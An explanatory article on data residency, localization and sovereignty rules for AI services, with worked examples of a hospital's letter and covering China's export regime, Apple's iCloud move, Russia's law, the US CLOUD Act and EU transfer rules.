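# Data residency rules and national demands that AI run on domestic computers

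## What it means for AI to run inside a country

Data residency is a commitment, in a law or a contract, to keep data in a named country or region. Governments and companies first made such commitments for ordinary records, such as company accounts, payment histories and medical files. AI services now read and write those same records, and many governments have started to ask that the computers running the AI also be within their borders.

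Data residency rules were spreading before AI became a reason for them. In *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, a body of mostly rich countries), Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez (2023) counted 96 explicit requirements to store or process data locally, across 40 countries. About half dated from after 2015. By 2026 the US government's yearly list of foreign trade barriers included more than 30 countries for restrictions on data or cloud computing, as the Canadian law professor Michael Geist reports in *The Global Battle for Data Control* (2026).

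A promise that a country's AI "runs at home" can mean that the data is stored in the country, that the model runs on chips in the country, or that no foreign government can give orders to the company that controls the computers. A service can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

### Training and inference

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers. Training is the computation that produces this file from data. It requires a developer to run thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Accelerators are chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), that suit the arithmetic AI models need. Inference is the computation the finished model performs each time it answers a request. It also needs accelerators, but far fewer for any single answer.

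A developer can train a model far from its users and then copy it to a data center on another continent. A hospital's or ministry's text normally enters at inference, when the model answers requests, so demands that AI run inside a country are mostly about inference. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that the company that trains a model is often not the one that serves answers from it, which matters when a government must decide which company to give orders to. Ansari also finds that the main rules on AI computing power apply to training. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but sets no threshold for inference. Residency rules instead apply where the customer's data is.

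### One letter, several places

Suppose a doctor at a Melbourne hospital has a long letter about a patient, saved as a Word file, and wants an AI service that the hospital rents to summarize it.

The doctor's software sends the letter to an internet address that belongs to the provider. The address may do very little to determine which machine processes the letter. *HACO* (2026), a paper on making AI services more reliable, describes platforms on which the address stays fixed while the provider picks the machine based on spare capacity and load.

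Before any model sees the letter, ordinary processors check the doctor's login, choose a route and pull the text out of the Word file. That last job exposes the whole letter. A help page, OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, lists text extraction among the steps that may happen outside the chosen region. This holds even for customers with "inference residency", OpenAI's promise to run the model itself on GPUs in that region. (An Australian customer can at present get the storage promise but not the GPU one.)

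Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through a service named Foundry, where the customer chooses a deployment type. If the customer asks a model to summarize a letter, the standard type keeps the letter within the customer's chosen geography. Under the "Global" type, Microsoft may process the letter in any geography where it has installed the model, but stored data stays where the customer asked. A letter stored in Australia can therefore be sent to Texas or Sweden for the few seconds a summary takes without breaching the storage promise. The model keeps no copy of the letter, because answering a request does not change the numbers that make up the model.

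Providers also monitor for misuse, which can create copies that the customer did not expect. Microsoft screens requests automatically and, when it detects signs of abuse, may set aside a sample of prompts and answers for its employees to review. The sample stays in the customer's geography. For deployments in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Microsoft promises that the reviewers are also located there. It makes no such promise for Australia, so an employee abroad could read the Melbourne letter on a screen even though the file never left the country.

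OpenAI's data storage rules differ by product. Customers of ChatGPT Business, a subscription for companies, can choose a storage region outside the United States. OpenAI still keeps a copy of every prompt and response in the United States for a limited time, for safety monitoring, according to its *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored*. For customers who connect their own software to its models, OpenAI keeps abuse logs for up to 30 days by default. Those who want storage outside the United States must first get approval for controls that leave nearly all their content out of the logs.

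The company that bills the hospital may not be the one that operates the machines. If the hospital picks an OpenAI model from Microsoft's Foundry catalog, Microsoft hosts it and OpenAI never receives the letter. If it picks Anthropic's Claude from the same catalog, Microsoft handles identity, billing and the interface, while Anthropic runs the model on infrastructure that Anthropic manages, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's documentation and support site.

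The hospital could avoid most of this by running a smaller model on its own servers, though data could still leave through other services, such as email. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) recommends this setup for patient data, on the ground that nothing then leaves the organization. But *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), a study of wildlife cameras that send alerts, found that moving the model onto a local computer did not by itself keep the pictures local. If the pictures arrived through a commercial mailbox, the mail provider still handled every one. A hospital has the same gap if it summarizes a letter on its own server and then emails the summary through a foreign mail service.

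### Which term covers which stage

People often confuse four common terms. For the hospital, data residency is usually a contract clause about where the saved letter and summary are stored. Data localization is a legal duty to store data inside the country, and under some laws to process it there too, so the hospital cannot negotiate it away. In-country processing means inference runs on machines in Australia, regardless of where the saved copy is stored. Sovereignty is a state's ability to govern and keep using a system without another state's permission.

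| | The saved letter | The model's run | Text extraction, safety copies, remote reviewers | Foreign orders to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data residency | Covered | Only if the contract adds it | Often left out | Not covered |
| Data localization | Covered | Covered if the law includes processing | Depends on the law's wording | Not covered |
| In-country processing | Not covered | Covered | Often left out | Not covered |
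| Sovereignty | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered, at least in aim |

The last column causes the most confusion. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that foreign companies can still access and manage the data that a localization law keeps in the country. They use "data sovereignty" only for full control, by law and in practice, over the data and the technology that stores and processes it.

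*AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, gives three definitions of sovereignty for computing power alone: the data centers stand on national territory, national firms own them, or national firms supply the chips. Hardly any country meets the third definition, since US firms design most advanced AI chips and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. US export controls on chips from Nvidia, the dominant designer, delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, as Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues report in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (2026). They define sovereignty more loosely, as a state's capacity to make its own decisions about AI while depending on others to varying degrees. A country that rents foreign machines could meet this definition if it had real alternatives, even though it would not be self-sufficient.

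### Territory and nationality

Governments claim authority over a data center mainly under two principles of international law. The territorial principle gives a state authority over conduct that takes place on its soil or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle gives it authority over its own citizens and companies, even when they act abroad.

If an American company runs the machines that hold the Melbourne letter, the two principles give authority to different governments. Australia can regulate the building and the people who work in it, while the United States can give orders to the company's headquarters. The US CLOUD Act relies on the second principle. It lets US authorities demand data from providers under US jurisdiction, wherever the data is stored. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) add a third possible claimant, the country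 whose residents the data describes. They also warn against treating a legal claim as control. Whether a government can obtain the data or stop the machines depends on its power to enforce its claim, the company's cooperation and agreements between states.

The same paper tries to measure how often the two principles diverge. It identifies the operators of 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, which the paper uses as a rough stand-in for computing capacity. Among projects with a reported AI use, the US share of value was 56%. Chinese companies accounted for 5% of the total value, and domestic operators for 11%.

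The 48% figure is a first estimate, and the paper presents it as one. Operators could not be identified for projects worth 36% of the total, and the US share would rise if any of them turned out to be American. But the projects were found by asking an AI search tool about "sovereign compute" schemes and partnerships with large companies, which probably favors big, well-publicized American deals. Collection also ended in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building. Even so, the figure is large enough to show that a data center's location is a poor guide to which government's orders its operator must follow.

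Data centers in one country can also be subject to the laws of several foreign countries. Malaysia has data centers of both Amazon Web Services and China's Alibaba. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) describes this as a trade-off in which Malaysia keeps the option of leaving either supplier, but both US and Chinese law can apply to data centers on its soil.

### The main kinds of rule

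The mildest common rule requires organizations to store data locally. Del Giovane and colleagues give the examples of Sweden, where firms had to keep their accounting records in the country for seven years, and the UK, where firms could keep accounts abroad if a copy stayed in the UK. Such rules exist mainly so that regulators and tax inspectors can see the books. Under a rule like the UK's, the hospital could send its letter anywhere for summarizing as long as it kept a copy in the country. Denmark dropped its local storage rule for business records in 2015 and asked only that firms be able to produce them easily for the authorities.

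A duty to process data locally also covers running the model. Australia's *My Health Records Act 2012*, still in force in July 2026, forbids storing, processing or handling information from the national health record system outside Australia. LegalVision's *Health Records Act*, a law firm's guide, puts the maximum fines at A$630,000 for a person and A$3.15 million for a company. Summarizing a letter is processing on any ordinary reading, so a "Global" deployment looks impossible for records in that system. A letter held only in the hospital's own files is a different case, because the ban applies to the national system. Within that system, the Act still lets the operator handle information abroad if it identifies nobody, and lets patients open their records while traveling.

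Small differences in wording can change what a residency rule covers. The Canadian province of New Brunswick requires public bodies to ensure that personal health information is stored only in Canada and "accessed only in Canada", with exceptions such as the patient's consent. The access requirement would apply to a safety reviewer in another country who reads a flagged letter, while a rule about storage alone would not.

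The strictest laws require data to be stored and processed locally and ban sending it abroad. More than two-thirds of the measures in the OECD count did this, including 91% of those in non-member countries and 35% of those in member countries.

Conditions on transfers let data leave a country if the destination or the recipient qualifies. Germany applies such conditions to health data in the cloud. Under section 393 of its social code, a provider may process the data in Germany, elsewhere in the EU, or in a country with an "adequacy decision", a formal EU finding that the country protects personal data well enough. BVMed, the German medical technology association, says that the cloud service also needs a security attestation under a federal catalog of criteria, and that the body processing the data needs an establishment in Germany. heise online's *Consultants* quotes a consultant named Sachs,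 who argues that Germany broke the EU's common privacy law by going beyond it. By that account, only the European Court of Justice could settle the matter.

Researchers disagree about whether conditions on transferring data abroad amount to localization. An OECD review of privacy guidelines concluded that the conditions in ordinary privacy laws do not necessarily do so. *Restrictions to Cross-Border Data Flows*, from the Brussels trade policy institute ECIPE, puts more weight on the effect of such conditions, which raise the cost of sending data abroad and may lead a firm to keep all its data at home even though no law requires it. These positions can both be correct, since the first concerns what laws require and the second concerns how firms respond. Counts of "localization laws" vary depending on which approach is used, and the OECD's count of 96 includes only explicit requirements.

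Public bodies can also pursue these aims when they buy cloud services, through purchasing terms and certificates. Colombia gave bidders for public cloud contracts extra points for having data centers in the country. South Korea's certificate for cloud services requires local data, operations staff based in Korea and Korean encryption methods, and no foreign provider has obtained it at the middle tier or above. France's SecNumCloud certificate requires providers of sensitive government services to be at least 61% EU-owned and immune from non-EU law. These examples come from Geist's summary of the American trade list, so the descriptions come from officials who were complaining about the rules. Geist objects that the list treats security measures and protectionism alike.

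Unlike storage and processing duties, rules of this last kind can apply to the operator. An American company can meet a requirement for an establishment in Germany by opening a subsidiary there. A Canadian federal proposal, by contrast, would exclude any supplier that foreign law could compel to give access to its data without Canada's written consent. Geist (2026) explains that even a Canadian subsidiary would be excluded if US law binds its parent.

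### Why governments make these demands

Four motives recur:

- **Privacy.** Governments want their own data protection law, and their own courts, to cover the medical and personal records of their residents.
- **Foreign legal access.** They fear that another state will order the operator to hand over data, perhaps in secret.
- **Fear of being cut off.** Sanctions and export controls have shown that decisions made abroad can restrict access to computing, as *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) notes.
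- **Domestic industry.** Keeping the work at home sends customers to local data centers and cloud companies.

Different motives for keeping data and AI in a country call for different rules. A local storage requirement may help a privacy regulator inspect a hospital's files, but it does not prevent foreign authorities from giving orders to the company that runs the servers. A local data center may create domestic business but still depend on another government's export licenses for its chips.

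Governments do not always state their real motives for requiring localization. Del Giovane and colleagues warn that a government may cite cybersecurity while pursuing industrial policy, and that outsiders often cannot tell. In a questionnaire by the OECD and the World Trade Organization, more than 70% of businesses saw no link, or were unsure of one, between localization and aims such as privacy, security or domestic innovation. Those businesses had an interest in the answer, since the same questionnaire found that localization could raise the cost of managing data by 15 to 55%.

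## China: local storage as a condition of doing business

China's data laws require some organizations to store data in mainland China, and require many others to meet conditions before sending certain data abroad. They don't require all data to stay in the country, though people often describe them that way. For AI, the conditions on sending data matter more than the storage requirement, because a request to a model abroad is itself an export. The conditions apply even to data that leaves only to be processed, which Microsoft's storage promise in Australia does not cover.

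### Who must store data in China

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires operators of "critical information infrastructure" to store in mainland China the personal information and "important data" that they collect there. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, lists the sectors covered: telecommunications, energy, transport, water, finance, public services and e-government, plus any other network whose failure could severely harm national security or people's livelihoods. A translator's note adds that the Chinese phrase for "within the PRC" means only the mainland, so a data center in Hong Kong counts as abroad.

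Two laws passed in 2021 brought more organizations under these rules. The Personal Information Protection Law, in DigiChina's *Translation*, extends the storage duty to state bodies and to any company that handles the data of more people than a threshold set by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The Data Security Law extends the export controls on important data to every other organization that holds such data.

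Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commit the state to support AI research and computing power, and raise the top fine for a company to 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million. According to *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the amendments did not change operators' obligations.

### Important data and the export assessment

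Bird & Bird's *An In-depth Analysis of China's Network Data Security Regime* points out that companies had to protect "important data" for more than three years without a central definition of it. A regulation in force since January 2025 now defines it. According to AppInChina's English text, *Regulation on Network Data Security Management*, data is important if tampering with, destroying, leaking or misusing it could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health.

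That test depends on what might happen if the data leaked, so a company cannot apply it by file type alone. Regulators for each industry and region supply the details. *An Overview of the Developments in China's Data Security and Important Data* (Zhou, Gao and Zhao, 2026) describes guidelines for 20 industrial sectors, with examples such as key process parameters in chemical plants. It also reports a May 2025 concession from the CAC that a company need not treat its data as important if it has received no notice and the data appears on no published list. Once notified, the company has two months to apply for a security assessment if it wants to keep exporting the data.

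The CAC uses security assessments to decide whether an export may go ahead. Exports of important data always require one. For personal information, the law also offers two lighter routes: a standard contract with the foreign recipient or certification by a specialized body.

Under the CAC's first thresholds, from 2022, a company needed an assessment if it handled the personal information of more than a million people, however few people's data it sent abroad. In March 2024 the CAC switched to counting only the people whose data leaves the country, with the count restarting every January. A retailer with 1.2 million customers that exports 50 ordinary records a year went from needing a full assessment to needing no filing. The table gives the current thresholds from *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (Hao, 2024).

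| What leaves China | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal information of fewer than 100,000 people | No filing |
| Ordinary personal information of 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information of fewer than 10,000 | Standard contract or certification |
| Ordinary personal information of 1 million people or more, or sensitive information of 10,000 or more | Security assessment |
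| Any important data | Security assessment |
| Any personal information from a critical infrastructure operator | Security assessment |

The 2024 rules also exempt some personal information regardless of volume. A company may send abroad what it needs to perform a contract with the person concerned, such as a flight booking, or to manage its own staff across borders. Free trade zones may write "negative lists" of data that still needs one of the three routes, and a company in the zone can export anything else without them. According to China Briefing's *How to Leverage China's FTZ Data Export Negative Lists* (2026), how much this helps a company depends on whether a list covers its industry.

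The CAC said it approved more than 90% of data exports in 2024 and that most refusals were due to missing consent, according to a *South China Morning Post* report by Chik. The CAC approved important data less often. Of the 298 assessments it had finished by March 2025, 44 involved important data, and seven of those failed (Loeb & Loeb, 2025). Counted by item, the CAC let 325 of 509 pieces of important data leave the country, or 64%. These figures exclude companies that kept their data in China to avoid the procedure, so they probably understate how much the rules restrict data exports.

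China was slow to punish companies for breaking these rules. In 2025, police penalized the Shanghai arm of the fashion house Dior for sending customer data to France without using any of the three routes, which Zhou and colleagues call the first publicly reported penalty of its kind. In July 2026, Shanghai regulators fined the travel company Ctrip a record 10 million yuan for exporting personal information without the required assessment. The maximum fine is 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue. The regulators did not explain what Ctrip had sent or where, as China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) notes, so other companies can learn little from the case.

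### What companies built in response

Apple's iCloud stores customers' photos, messages, documents and backups. In July 2017 Apple agreed to invest $1 billion in a data center in Guizhou, a province in southern China, with the state-owned firm Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD). On February 28, 2018, Apple transferred operation of iCloud for all mainland accounts to GCBD to comply with China's rules on cloud computing, according to Caixin Global's *Apple Hands Off China iCloud Data Operations* (2018). Apple's terms now name GCBD as the provider of the service there.

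In 2018 Apple also moved the encryption keys for Chinese iCloud accounts from the United States to China. Apple held the keys to most of what iCloud stored, and anyone with the keys can read the files. Before the move, any government that wanted an account's contents had to go through the American legal system. Nellis and Cadell (2018), in *Apple moves to store iCloud keys in China, raising human rights fears*, reported that the move would give Chinese authorities far easier access. Apple said that it would build no "backdoor". It also said that more than 99.9% of its iCloud users in China had chosen to stay (MacRumors, 2018). This figure is weak evidence that they accepted the risk, since the alternatives were to close the account or register it in another country.

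Construction of the data center lagged behind the legal change. In July 2018 GCBD put the data on servers of China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, according to a second report by MacRumors (2018). A 2021 *New York Times* investigation (reprinted by Business Standard) found that the Guizhou center was still about a month from its planned completion. It also identified a second site in Inner Mongolia. State employees physically managed the computers. China had refused to allow the encryption technology that Apple used elsewhere, and the keys were stored in the same data centers as the files they unlocked.

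Amazon gave up control of the machines before Apple did, when it sold the infrastructure of its Chinese cloud to its local partner, Beijing Sinnet, in November 2017.

Tesla's later case bears more directly on AI. In May 2021, two weeks after the CAC published draft rules for car data, Tesla announced a data center in China to store what its cars there record. The final rules set out six general categories of important data, according to Jamestown Foundation's *China's "Important Data" Regime Challenges Global Norms*. One covers video from outside the vehicle that shows faces or license plates, which is much of what a driving system learns from. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors in January 2025 that China would not let the company send its training video abroad, and that the US government would not let it train in China.

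A draft regulation that the CAC published in August 2026 would make part of Apple's arrangement a general rule for companies that handle the data of 10 million people or more and meet further tests of importance. They would have to store the data in a mainland data center whose managing entity has a Chinese national as its legal representative or ultimate controller, according to Reed Smith's *China proposes enhanced data protection rules for large-scale personal information handlers* (2026). A foreign-owned data center might therefore qualify by appointing a Chinese legal representative. An earlier draft, from November 2025, instead required the person in charge of the data center to be a Chinese national without foreign residency.

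A large company would have to keep its data in an approved Chinese data center but could still send a copy abroad, because both drafts allow exports under the ordinary rules. Reed Smith expects the 2024 exemptions to survive. Geopolitechs' *China drafts rule requiring big tech to store personal data* therefore goes too far when it concludes from that earlier draft that Western companies could no longer transfer data from China directly to headquarters.

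### What this means for a foreign model

Suppose a furniture retailer in Shanghai wants an American model, running in Singapore, to sort its customers' complaints. A complaint with a name and address is personal information, so each request is an export. If fewer than 100,000 customers complain in a year, the retailer needs no filing, but it must still inform them and, where it relies on their consent, get separate consent for the transfer. A complaint about an injury from a broken chair contains medical information, which the law treats as sensitive, and exporting even one would require a standard contract or certification. The retailer could argue that it needs the model to perform its contract with the customer, but the official examples are bookings, payments and deliveries, and a complaint can be sorted without a foreign model. It could also remove the personal details before sending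 the complaints.

A bank would find this much harder. If regulators class it as critical infrastructure, every export of customer data needs an assessment unless an exemption applies. For organizations in that position, the practical choice is a model that runs in mainland China.

Different rules apply to models offered to the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a provider of generative AI to people in the mainland must keep its output within Chinese content law. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. The measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The retailer could therefore let its staff use the model on complaints without registering anything, but a chatbot on its website would fall under the measures.

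The CAC can have an unregistered foreign chatbot blocked. The 2023 measures give it this power over any non-compliant service from abroad, and the Cybersecurity Law gives it a similar power over prohibited information from outside the country. Storing the data in China would not make up for the missing registration, because registration concerns what the model produces.

To enter the Chinese market officially, a foreign developer would need a registered service and most likely a Chinese partner to run it on mainland machines. The developer would have to install its model file, its most valuable asset, on computers that someone else controls. If the service reached 10 million users, the draft rule on data centers could apply to their stored conversations. Few American developers have got that far. OpenAI and Anthropic have left mainland China off their lists of supported countries, partly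 because of American policy. Apple looked for a local model instead, and Alibaba's chairman said in February 2025 that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China. Models with openly published weights are the exception, since a Chinese company can download one and run it in China, though the company would have to register any public service itself.

### Russia

Russia adopted a simpler rule and enforced it erratically. Since September 2015, Law 242-FZ has required anyone who collects Russian citizens' personal data to record and store it in databases in Russia. The law originally let companies keep another copy abroad. Since July 2025, an amendment has barred them from using foreign databases when they collect the data.

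Russia blocked LinkedIn, the first prominent target, in November 2016 after a court found that it had not complied. Other large American companies did not comply either but stayed online for years. In 2019 parliament introduced larger fines, up to 18 million rubles for a repeat offense, and courts later fined Google, Facebook and Twitter amounts that were trivial for companies of their size.

Foreign companies did not build AI data centers in Russia in response to its data localization law. Russia's main AI computers belong to domestic companies, chiefly the bank Sber and the search company Yandex, which had their own reasons to build them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western export controls cut off its supply of advanced chips, and the American cloud companies stopped taking new customers there. It is hard to say what the law would have achieved without the war, but it had been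 in force for more than six years before the invasion, and no American hyperscaler had opened a major cloud region in Russia in that time. China had the same kind of rule, but companies were much less willing to lose its market.

### Whose access should people fear?

Human rights groups object that local storage puts people's data within reach of the government best placed to punish them. Chinese law gives this objection a firm basis. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to help the police and security agencies. The Data Security Law, as translated in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), requires organizations to cooperate when those agencies obtain data, and they can be fined up to 500,000 yuan for refusing. The agencies must follow "strict approval procedures", but the state sets these procedures and neither provision mentions a court. Amnesty International's *When Profits Threaten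 Privacy* (2018) called the resulting access "virtually unfettered".

Apple's promise of no backdoor does not rule out government access, because an operator that has the keys and a legal duty to help can open a file without one. The terms of the Chinese service also give Apple and GCBD access to everything a customer stores, as Israel Defense's *Apple to Hand Chinese iCloud to China's Government-Owned GBCD* (2018) reported. The public evidence does not show how often the authorities have used their power to require such help.

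Critics also argue that moving data does not make it safer. When Apple announced the transfer, the Cryptography Engineering blog post *Apple in China* (2018) examined how secure the data was regardless of where it was stored, and its title raised the question of the keys. A Chinese enforcement case supports the critics. In 2025 regulators in Guiyang, Guizhou's capital, found that a company's data had been flowing abroad, despite the equipment's location, because untrained staff had switched on cloud synchronization on a device open to the internet. Local storage does make inspection easier, and the draft rule would hold data centers to national security standards. Those gains come from inspection and standards, though, and a government could impose the standards on foreign data centers by contract.

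Foreign access is also a real risk, as defenders of localization point out. While Apple kept the keys in America, American agencies could seek Chinese users' files through American courts. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed the US National Security Agency collecting foreigners' data from large American internet companies, including Apple. China has responded by barring organizations in the country from giving data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval, and serious breaches can bring a fine of 5 million yuan. A US company that receives an American order for data in China may therefore have to break one country's law or the other's. The iCloud arrangement only partly protects against American access, because Apple is still an American company and the terms give it access to the files, which leaves US authorities room to argue that it can produce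 them.

The case for localization is strongest for data whose exposure would harm the state or an industry, such as power grid records, because the main threat is foreign and the home government usually has access already. The surveillance objection is stronger for a private person's photos and messages. A Chinese dissident has more to fear from the Chinese police, who can arrest him, than from a foreign agency that may read his messages. The objection is weaker where the police need a judge's order, so it counts less against localization in general than against localization in China or Russia.

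Encryption with keys that only the user holds would protect stored files from both governments. It helps less with AI, because a model ordinarily has to process a request unencrypted, so users have to trust whoever runs the machine. In China, companies that run registered chatbots must assist the security agencies.

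## US access to data held in Europe

A hospital in Paris can rent an American AI service that stores its patients' letters and runs the model in France, but a prosecutor in New York may still be able to get the letters through an American court order to the company. European customers of American clouds therefore worry about the government of the company's home country, whereas Apple's users in China had more to fear from the government of the country where the servers are. Many European customers are exposed, since three very large non-EU providers hold over 70% of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

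### The Microsoft Ireland dispute

In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to hand over the emails, which it stored in Dublin.

The two sides disagreed about where the search would take place. Prosecutors argued that a Microsoft employee could fetch the emails from the United States, so no search would take place in Ireland. Microsoft argued that a warrant authorizes a search where the files are, and that the 1986 law on stored communications gave judges no power outside the country. A federal appeals court agreed with Microsoft in July 2016. Judges elsewhere then declined to follow that ruling, notably in cases about Google, which moved files between countries automatically and could not always tell where a file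 was.

The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. In March, Congress passed the CLOUD Act as part of a spending bill, and prosecutors obtained a new warrant under the act. The Court then dismissed the case as moot without deciding it.

### What the CLOUD Act requires

The CLOUD Act settled the argument in the prosecutors' favor by requiring providers to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. The duty applies to companies that offer the public electronic communications services, or computer storage or processing over a network. This very probably includes companies that run AI models for customers.

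The company must also be under the jurisdiction of American courts. American companies are, and a European company can be if it does enough business in the United States. A court can also order an American parent company to hand over data held by its European subsidiary if the parent controls that data. If the Paris hospital uses an OpenAI model that Microsoft hosts, the order would go to Microsoft.

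A company can be made to hand over only the data it still has when an order arrives. That includes any saved chats, uploaded documents and safety logs, but not prompts it deleted after answering them. Courts can also require a company to keep data for longer. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, a requirement that lasted until September.

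The CLOUD Act left the older law's tests in place, and they depend on the kind of data.

| What investigators want | What they need | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, connection times | A subpoena; the data must be relevant to the investigation | A prosecutor or grand jury |
| Other records, such as who wrote to whom | A court order; specific facts must show that the records are relevant and material | A judge |
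| Content, such as emails, prompts and files | In practice a warrant, on probable cause that the data contains evidence of a crime | A judge |

Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, described the warrant requirement in the last row to a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026. She said a judge must find probable cause that the data contains evidence of a serious and specific crime, such as terrorism or child abuse. She was right that a judge must find probable cause, but American warrants are not limited to serious crimes. The Act applies that limit to requests in the other direction, when a foreign government with a special agreement asks an American company for data.

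Those agreements also affect how a company can object. The Act lets a provider ask the court, within 14 days, to cancel or narrow an order for the content of a foreign customer's account if compliance would risk breaking another country's law. That country must have an agreement with the United States under the Act, as Britain and Australia do. The EU opened talks in 2019 but had no agreement by mid-2025, so a conflict with French or German law was not grounds for such a request.

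A provider that receives a US order for data held in Europe can object on grounds of comity, the courtesy that courts owe to other countries' laws. The judge then weighs how much the investigation needs the data, how specific the request is, whether investigators could get the data another way, and each country's interests. American judges have often required disclosure anyway. They can also forbid the provider to tell the customer about the order.

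Intelligence agencies rely on a different law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets the government direct American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the program's rules each year, but no judge approves individual targets, and the agencies need not suspect them of a crime. Section 702 poses a greater risk to a ministry or a defense company than a criminal warrant does, though European critics often conflate it with the law governing those warrants.

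### What the companies said under oath

On June 10, 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could swear that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without France's explicit agreement. He said he could not, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. He added that Microsoft resisted unfounded requests and that no European company had been affected in recent years. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* gives the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

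The same answer would have been correct at any time since 2018. But Microsoft had only just completed its "EU Data Boundary", a program to store and process European customers' data within the EU and its close neighbors, and the testimony showed that the boundary did not bind American courts.

The lower-house inquiry that heard de Bilbao questioned Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) together (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). Cyrielle Chatelain, the deputy who led the questioning, asked whether the companies would be legally bound to hand over French data once an American judge had rejected their objections. De Bilbao replied that Microsoft contests such requests in court and has never disclosed the data of a European public body. She said there had been one case in three years for private companies but gave no details, so it is unclear how this fits with Carniaux's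 answer. AWS called the question hypothetical, saying it had never given the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. Google said it obeys judges in every country where it operates. Chatelain took Microsoft's and AWS's refusal to say yes or no as a yes, and she was right about the law.

All these figures come from the companies, and secrecy rules limit what they may publish. Google, for example, can report FISA requests only in wide bands, such as 0 to 500. Even if the companies' counts are right, the CLOUD Act and FISA need not be useless, contrary to what Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, remarked. Investigators mostly want the accounts of individual suspects, many of them Americans, whose files happen to be abroad, so a law can be very useful to them even if it is hardly ever used to obtain a French hospital's data.

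### Europe's rules on sending data abroad

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets conditions for sending personal data outside the EU. A company may send data to a country that has an adequacy decision from the European Commission. Otherwise, it can sign Commission-approved standard contractual clauses with the recipient. Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* describes both routes. European regulators also count remote access as a transfer, such as when an engineer in Seattle opens a file stored in Frankfurt.

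Under the GDPR, EU countries recognize a foreign court order only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government asks another to collect evidence. A warrant that an American prosecutor serves directly on Microsoft has no such basis. Other parts of the GDPR may permit disclosure in rare cases, for instance to save a life. Otherwise, a company risks a European fine of up to 4% of its worldwide revenue if it obeys the warrant and punishment for contempt in the United States if it refuses.

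The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, two arrangements that had let companies send personal data freely to the United States. In both cases, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the Court found that American surveillance fell short of EU standards on privacy and redress. Both cases grew out of complaints about Facebook by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. In the 2020 judgment, known as Schrems II, the Court found that surveillance under Section 702 went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no independent court to complain to. It let exporters keep using standard contractual clauses, but required them to check whether the destination country's law would defeat the clauses and, if so, to add protection such as encryption.

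In guidance issued after the ruling, European regulators considered a company that sends personal data to a cloud provider in a country whose agencies have excessive powers. If the provider needs the data unencrypted to do its work, the regulators could think of no technical measure that would make the transfer acceptable. This matters for AI because a provider whose model summarizes a patient's letter, for example, needs the letter unencrypted.

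The current arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, was a response to Schrems II. In October 2022, President Biden signed an executive order that limited surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate. The order and a regulation by the attorney general created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints (Ecovis, *EU Court Upholds the Validity of the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*). In July 2023, the European Commission declared US protection adequate for data sent to companies that sign up to the Framework's rules.

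The General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the Framework in September 2025. Some websites wrongly state that an EU court struck it down that year. The General Court found that the Framework gives protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own, according to A&O Shearman's *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*. The challenger, Latombe, the deputy who later chaired the French inquiry, appealed to the Court of Justice on October 31, 2025. An appeal does not suspend the Framework, and the Commission still treated it as part of existing law in its proposal of June 3, 2026.

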